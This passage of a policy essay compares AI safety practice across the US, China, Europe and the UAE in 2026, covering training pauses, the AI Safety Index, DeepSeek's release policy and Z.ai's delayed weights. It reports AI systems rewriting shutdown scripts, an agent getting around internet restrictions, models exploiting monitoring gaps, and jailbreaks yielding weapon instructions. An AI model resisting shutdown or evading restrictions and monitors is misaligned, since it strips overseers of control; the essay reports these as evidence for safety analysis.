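Public examples of Chinese officials making the same argument are harder to find. They more often complain about American export controls and call for international rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi asked for safeguards at the White House in September 2026 while Trump resisted them. Xi's position demands little of Chinese developers while China's own frameworks on catastrophic risk remain voluntary. If Chinese leaders regulate companies less strictly whenever they think China is behind, as the Carnegie history argues, competition could weaken Chinese rules without any official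 saying so.

### Open weights as national strategy

China's government has made open-source AI part of its economic plans. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council promised support for open-source communities and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards student credit and staff evaluations. China is also using open-source AI to court other countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

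Releasing models for download suits a country that is short of advanced chips. Foreign users can run the models on their own computers, so a Chinese developer can win those users without paying for the hardware to serve them. In exchange, the developer gives up the power to monitor users or withdraw a model. This resembles the model of an AI race, in which a team accepts less safety for a better position.

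The resemblance is imperfect because companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. If officials do restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, rivalry between states will have led both to the release of open weights and to limits on them.

### Two companies that slowed down

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training without a legal order. OpenAI, which went first, gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. A model at that level could attack well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra could do this but could no longer rule it out, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026).

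OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI used the time to improve its monitoring, which is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

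*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that, despite the two-week pause in frontier model training, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Sceptics asked how outsiders could check that the work had met OpenAI's standard, or tell whether the company had paused for safety or because a training run was going badly.

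A month later OpenAI paused work again, this time stopping training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the second in three months.

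On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No accident had preceded the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days, so its new shareholders would bear part of the cost.

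*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. A reader of the post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway, but outsiders have no way to check this.

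Neither delay refutes the race model, because the model allows a leading team some caution. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 if *e* were 1 and 0.6 if *e* were 0.5. Amodei reasons similarly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he answers the objection about China by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

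OpenAI's August pause is harder to fit into the model, because the company was under heavy pressure to catch up commercially. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, 刘 reports, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. The most likely explanation, which the model omits, is that OpenAI's own systems had already attacked another company, and a repeat could have led to lawsuits, action by regulators and lost customers long before anyone won the race.

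Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In the model's terms, the practice would raise *c* by attracting better staff. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race for capability. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

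### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. The United States and China made a start in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington and the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. In China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and work together against misuse of AI. Roytburg calls the dialogue their first on AI, although officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024.

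BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence but did not define the term, which the White House said they had adopted in September. The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

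A day later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but an officer in either country would not know what it requires.

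None of these understandings is known to limit what a company may train or release. The incident channel could still help. In the earlier example, once each team knows its own capability, learning the other team's capability does not raise the risk, and at the lower level of enmity it cuts the risk from 64% to 49%.

Whether the United States needs a firmer agreement depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, after outside evaluators inside companies and joint limits among democracies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, 2026). He would pause first, partly to show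 China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

### Whether rivals become alike

Rivalry has made the two governments' policies more alike in some ways. Both have used or proposed export controls on AI models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration praised the "geostrategic value" of open models, and the following month OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

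Competition between states need not make developers' safety practices alike. In the race model, teams that know only their own capability choose different safety levels. With two teams and *e* at 1, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team at 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. A Chinese developer that takes fewer precautions than an American one might do so because it is behind. No Chinese developer is known to have announced a delay like Anthropic's, though one may have slowed down privately.

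The United States and China also differ in how their developers could slow down together. Competition law may restrict American companies from agreeing to do so, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. He is asking Congress to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A Chinese executive who shared his concern could not campaign publicly for such a law, but if the executive persuaded the country's leadership, it could order every developer in China to slow down at once.

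## What developers in each regime do

American developers publish much more about their safety work than Chinese ones. But the best and worst American companies are further apart than the American and Chinese averages, and a French company comes last in the main international ranking. Chinese practice changed during 2026, when Zhipu delayed publishing a model's weights because the model was good at hacking, and DeepSeek adopted its first policy on catastrophic risk.

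### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas each knew best. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

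The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives each company's overall result and its grades in two of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. "Current harms" mainly covers model performance on public safety benchmarks, but also includes privacy, past incidents and military use.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
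|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), already found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the rest, but reported signs that some of the others might catch up. Since then, Meta has risen from D to D+, Z.ai has slipped from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek have both fallen from D to F.

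### How much regime explains

The six American and European companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of a little less than a full letter grade.

Regime type accounts for about 22% of the variance in the nine companies' scores. The other 78% is variation among companies under the same broad type of government. The squared differences between each company's score and the overall average of 1.27 add up to 5.72. If every company had scored its own group's average, they would add up to 1.29, and 1.29 / 5.72 is about 22%.

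There are so few companies that leaving out Mistral alone would raise this figure to 43%. Chance could also produce a gap this large. Of the 84 ways to pick three companies from the nine, ten give an average of 0.74 or lower, so a random draw would produce one that low about 12% of the time.

A company's technical position may affect its safety practices more than its government does. The top three companies in the index have also led in capability for years. Meta, xAI and Mistral, the Western companies outside that group, average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies. On this evidence, the gap between the regimes comes entirely from those three American companies.

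However, this comparison could hide an effect of regime if democracy helped the most careful companies become leaders. Anthropic's founders and Chinese founders could both leave a rival and raise billions of dollars, but Chinese founders could not publicly oppose government policy as Anthropic's could.

Mistral's last place is weak evidence against the idea that strict European law makes companies careful. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, and the Act also covers American companies that sell in Europe. The institute mainly criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissing them, an attitude that a law cannot easily change.

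### What the grades reward

Companies decide what to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will get a bad grade from the institute. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators also favour Western companies more directly. The institute gives companies credit for answering its survey, signing the EU's Code of Practice and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists China's rules on reporting incidents to the authorities, but companies get less visible credit for reports that the public rarely sees.

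The institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Whether a company answered the survey doesn't fully explain its score, either. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, but their scores differ by only 0.01.

The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves. Here Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral. Converted back into points, the letter grades average about 1.4 for the Chinese companies and 1.2 for the others, but because the letters are rounded, this gap is too small to show which group did better. In risk assessment, all three Chinese companies got an F. They are weakest at testing for dangerous capabilities, or at publishing such tests, and China's registration procedure does not require either.

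The institute also thinks the Chinese companies' ratings for frameworks and governance largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If so, regulation may have raised some of their grades.

Models also vary widely within China in how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports a test by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI auditing tools. MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude withstood every jailbreak in the test, DeepSeek's model withstood 87%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 withstood 42%. One Alibaba model withstood 84% and another 32%, so neither the regime nor the company alone determines how well a model resists misuse.

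### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, took a different approach and counted publications. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from Reuters:

| Safety disclosure | Models | Share |
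|---|---|---|
| Results that readers could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The same, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The percentages are low partly because SemiAnalysis counted each version of a model separately. A developer that publishes thorough results for its flagship model and none for nine smaller versions would score only 10%, and Chinese companies often release many versions at once. Most models from 2021 and 2022 were also too weak to need testing for catastrophic capabilities. The lack of results at launch is harder to excuse. Nine companies had results available at launch only nine times in nearly six years, and later results cannot affect the decision to publish a model's weights.

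SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and nobody seems to have counted Western releases by the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish a long safety report with each major model, so the Western share would almost certainly be higher. It would still fall well short of 100%, because in 2025 Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one.

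Some Chinese safety test results are not fully public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. It anonymised most of the results, so people who download the models do not know which did worst.

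### Promises made before 2026

Chinese companies had made safety promises well before DeepSeek published its policy. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 that an industry alliance linked to CAICT had drawn up. They promised to test their models, maintain safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) that compared these commitments with Western ones, the two sides are converging.

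The Western commitments went further in one respect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was not enforced, and it was about as easy for Zhipu in Beijing to neglect as for Mistral in Paris. Both signed, but more than two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish a full framework.

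Others did follow through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. DeepSeek was not yet among them. It appeared to have done no safety testing before releasing version 3.2 of its model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

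On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on what it calls systemic risks. It wrote that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause such harm, as TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports. The policy sets out how the company will decide whether to release a model:

1. DeepSeek assesses the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), it considers what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that is able to deceive people but shows no inclination to do so counts as less dangerous than one that does.
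2. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, which users can reach only through a company's own service.
3. It places the model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3, for each area.
4. It decides separately whether to offer the model online and whether to publish the weights. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the filters on its own servers, because those filters do not come with the download.
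5. If the model is in L2 or L3 in any area, an ethics committee must approve publication of the weights.
6. DeepSeek states in the documentation for each new model which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | pass the normal safety assessment |
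| L2 | equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | compare the risk with "red lines", reduce it, consider a phased release, get committee approval |
| L3 | equal to or above the leading closed models | document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, get committee approval |

For red lines, which mark intolerable levels of risk, DeepSeek refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

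TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model's tier is set separately for each risk area, not by its overall ranking. A new model that knows less biology than the best open-weight model but is better at hacking would be in L1 for biology and L2 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek could offer it online but would need the committee's approval to publish the weights.

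DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. But some committee members have a commercial interest in releasing models, and all work for a company its founder controls.

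### What the tiers leave open

The policy's main weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose testers could score hacking ability from 0 to 100, the red line is 60, and the strongest open-weight model scores 50. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L2, so DeepSeek must compare it with the red line. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, a new DeepSeek model that scores 62 is only in L1 and has to pass the normal assessment but not the stricter one, even though it is above the red line.

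This makes some sense for a single company, because releasing a model weaker than those already available adds little to the existing danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level of caution for all of them.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Outsiders may therefore learn that the committee approved a model but not how close the model came to a red line.

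OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has similar weaknesses:

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | cyberattacks, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | cyberattacks, chemical and biological, AI self-improvement |
| **Levels** | relative to other companies' models, then red lines | "High" and "Critical", described in words |
| **Review** | committee of staff, with outside experts if needed | advisory group of staff |
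| **Final decision on release** | committee must approve L2 and L3 weights | company leadership |

DeepSeek's committee formally has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, whose advice the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and remove its leaders' power to override the group's advice. The institute also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

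OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, while DeepSeek's tiers determine only what the company may release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the earliest American policies all set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Several companies have since weakened those conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in 2026. DeepSeek published its policy too recently for anyone to know whether the company will hold back a model that customers want.

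### Outside tests of DeepSeek

A week before publishing the policy, DeepSeek received an unflattering report on V4 Pro 0813, its most capable open-weight model. It had paid Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation, to assess the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and did not review, revise or veto the findings.

In some of the tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro could interfere with a script meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script in 40% of these tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. Faisal (2026) stresses in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that this happened in scripted tests, not in ordinary use. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the evaluators found improvements but people could still bypass the safeguards.

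A different Chinese safety group had reached a similar conclusion in October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

DeepSeek let Concordia, an outside organization, publish an embarrassing number, which is good evidence that the commissioned assessment was independent. But Concordia helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses, and it may hope for more work from the company. A bigger problem is that the report appeared more than three months after DeepSeek released the model for download on 13 August. The higher figure, 40%, applies to anyone who runs the downloaded model without adding filters. The new policy does not appear to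 require an outside assessment before DeepSeek publishes weights.

Concordia's monitoring platform covers American and Chinese models. It calculates a risk index that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities and falls with better safeguards. In an early set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index recorded rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

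The GPT and Claude models kept a low risk index in every area, although they were among the most capable. This supports the view that leading American developers' advantage goes beyond better documentation. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier in cyberattacks and then improved, which suggests that Chinese companies can close part of the gap quickly when they work on it.

### Z.ai's staged releases

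On 14 August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls.

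Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, and have set no date for ending that restriction.

A two-week delay gives defenders time to find and fix some flaws before attackers have the same tool. It does little to prevent later attacks, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. Still, Z.ai gave up a little of its lead over rivals for safety, and no known Chinese rule required it to. It had published no safety framework for its previous model, GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

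The company has since repeated the delay, launching GLM-5.4 in November without open weights. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its plan to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggest that other companies took similar steps that October, with ByteDance setting up a new safety department and Moonshot limiting its Kimi models' help with cyberattacks.

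### What prompted the change

DeepSeek has not explained why it published its policy when it did, and the evidence fits several motives.

Chinese regulation probably explains at least the committee, which has almost the same name as the ethics committees that the April 2026 rules require. Officials were also paying more attention to open weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts expected regulation to change because Chinese models were catching up with the best closed ones. A company that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to show that it can do so carefully before officials decide whether it can continue. DeepSeek opened its policy by defending open weights, which fits this motive.

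European law may have influenced DeepSeek's policy. The policy shares the term "systemic risk" with the EU's AI Act, and its four risk areas closely match the four compulsory ones in the Code of Practice. The main difference is that the European list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. If the Commission considers one of DeepSeek's models a systemic risk, the company will need something like this policy. DeepSeek could also have borrowed the terms because researchers everywhere use them.

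刘 places DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to delay training. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November came only three days before DeepSeek's, too late to have prompted a 12-page policy and a new committee. Rivals' announcements may have had more influence over the whole year, because each one made companies without a policy look careless. SemiAnalysis's embarrassing count in October would have added to that pressure.

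Growing capability is the simplest explanation, and it underlies the others. While DeepSeek was well behind the frontier, it could assume that publishing its weights would give attackers little they did not already have. That assumption fails as its models catch up, which is the situation its L2 and L3 tiers describe. Z.ai's case is clearer because the company named the model's hacking ability as the reason for the delay.

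If capability is the main cause, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax should each adopt similar policies as their own models approach the frontier. If regulation is the main cause, they should adopt them at about the same time, regardless of their models' capabilities.

### Does China lead in AI governance?

In late 2025, the Nature opinion article "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage" argued that China's commitment to regulation made it well suited to lead international efforts, and that other governments should join the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. One scientist quoted in Nature called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world.

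Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied that people should judge Chinese governance by how the models behave. In about five minutes, his group used a simple, well-known jailbreak to get models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give detailed instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had blocked the same method long before and closed the group's accounts after a single attempt. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that its experts took up to seven hours to break some models.

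DeepSeek's own research supports part of this criticism. DeepSeek reported in a technical paper that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. It said a separate control system on its servers solved the problem, but Colville's group ran its tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

Colville attributes the weakness to politics, arguing that the government's plans for rapid AI adoption and open-source models take priority over safety when they conflict. An official commentary on one of China's safety frameworks said the framework would help win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. A Stanford University brief quoted by The Decoder also found some evidence that Chinese developers may focus less on AI safety than American developers do.

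The two sides partly address different things. The Nature article is about rules and diplomacy, where China has been more active than the United States. Colville is right that active regulators have not produced strong safeguards against misuse, as one would expect when the compulsory tests deal mainly with political and social content and allow one bad answer in ten.

The political explanation is less convincing. OpenAI blocked the jailbreak although no American law required it to, so the comparison is better evidence about companies' incentives than about governments' intentions. OpenAI had more paying customers to lose and could expect lawsuits and hostile press coverage, so regime type still matters, but through courts and newspapers rather than regulation. MiniMax's perfect score in the Holistic AI test suggests that a Chinese company can build strong safeguards against jailbreaks if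 it chooses to. Colville also thought that China could not reverse course on open source. A year later, Z.ai and DeepSeek had kept their weights open but begun to attach conditions to them, a middle course that Colville did not consider.

### G42 and access to American chips

Abu Dhabi is a second authoritarian case. G42, its best-known AI company, has private investors but close ties to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 made the same promise in Seoul as Zhipu and Mistral, and kept it by publishing a safety framework in February 2025, nearly two years before DeepSeek did.

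G42's framework starts with two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each, the company set capability thresholds and linked them to four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security for the model's weights. An internal board oversees the process, and G42 promised regular outside reviews. The framework is much closer to the American ones than to anything a Chinese company had published at the time.

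G42 had an unusual reason to adopt American practices. It needs advanced American chips and can buy them only with US government approval. It reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. As part of the deal, G42 gave the American and UAE governments binding assurances that it would develop AI securely and responsibly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

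There is no public evidence that Washington demanded the safety framework itself. The known conditions mainly concern keeping chips and technology away from China, and G42 could meet them without ever testing a model for biological risks. The framework has also placed little burden on the company so far, because its own models are well behind the frontier. K2 Think, a reasoning model G42 launched with an Abu Dhabi university in 2025, was adapted from one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi government laboratory behind the Falcon models, also signed the Seoul commitments but does not appear to have published a comparable framework.

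G42 shows that a developer under a closed autocracy can adopt a Western-style framework when it wants something from a foreign government. Chinese airlines improved their safety under similar pressure from American regulators. Chinese AI developers want American chips at least as much as G42 does, but no known US rule would let them buy more chips in exchange for testing their models more carefully.
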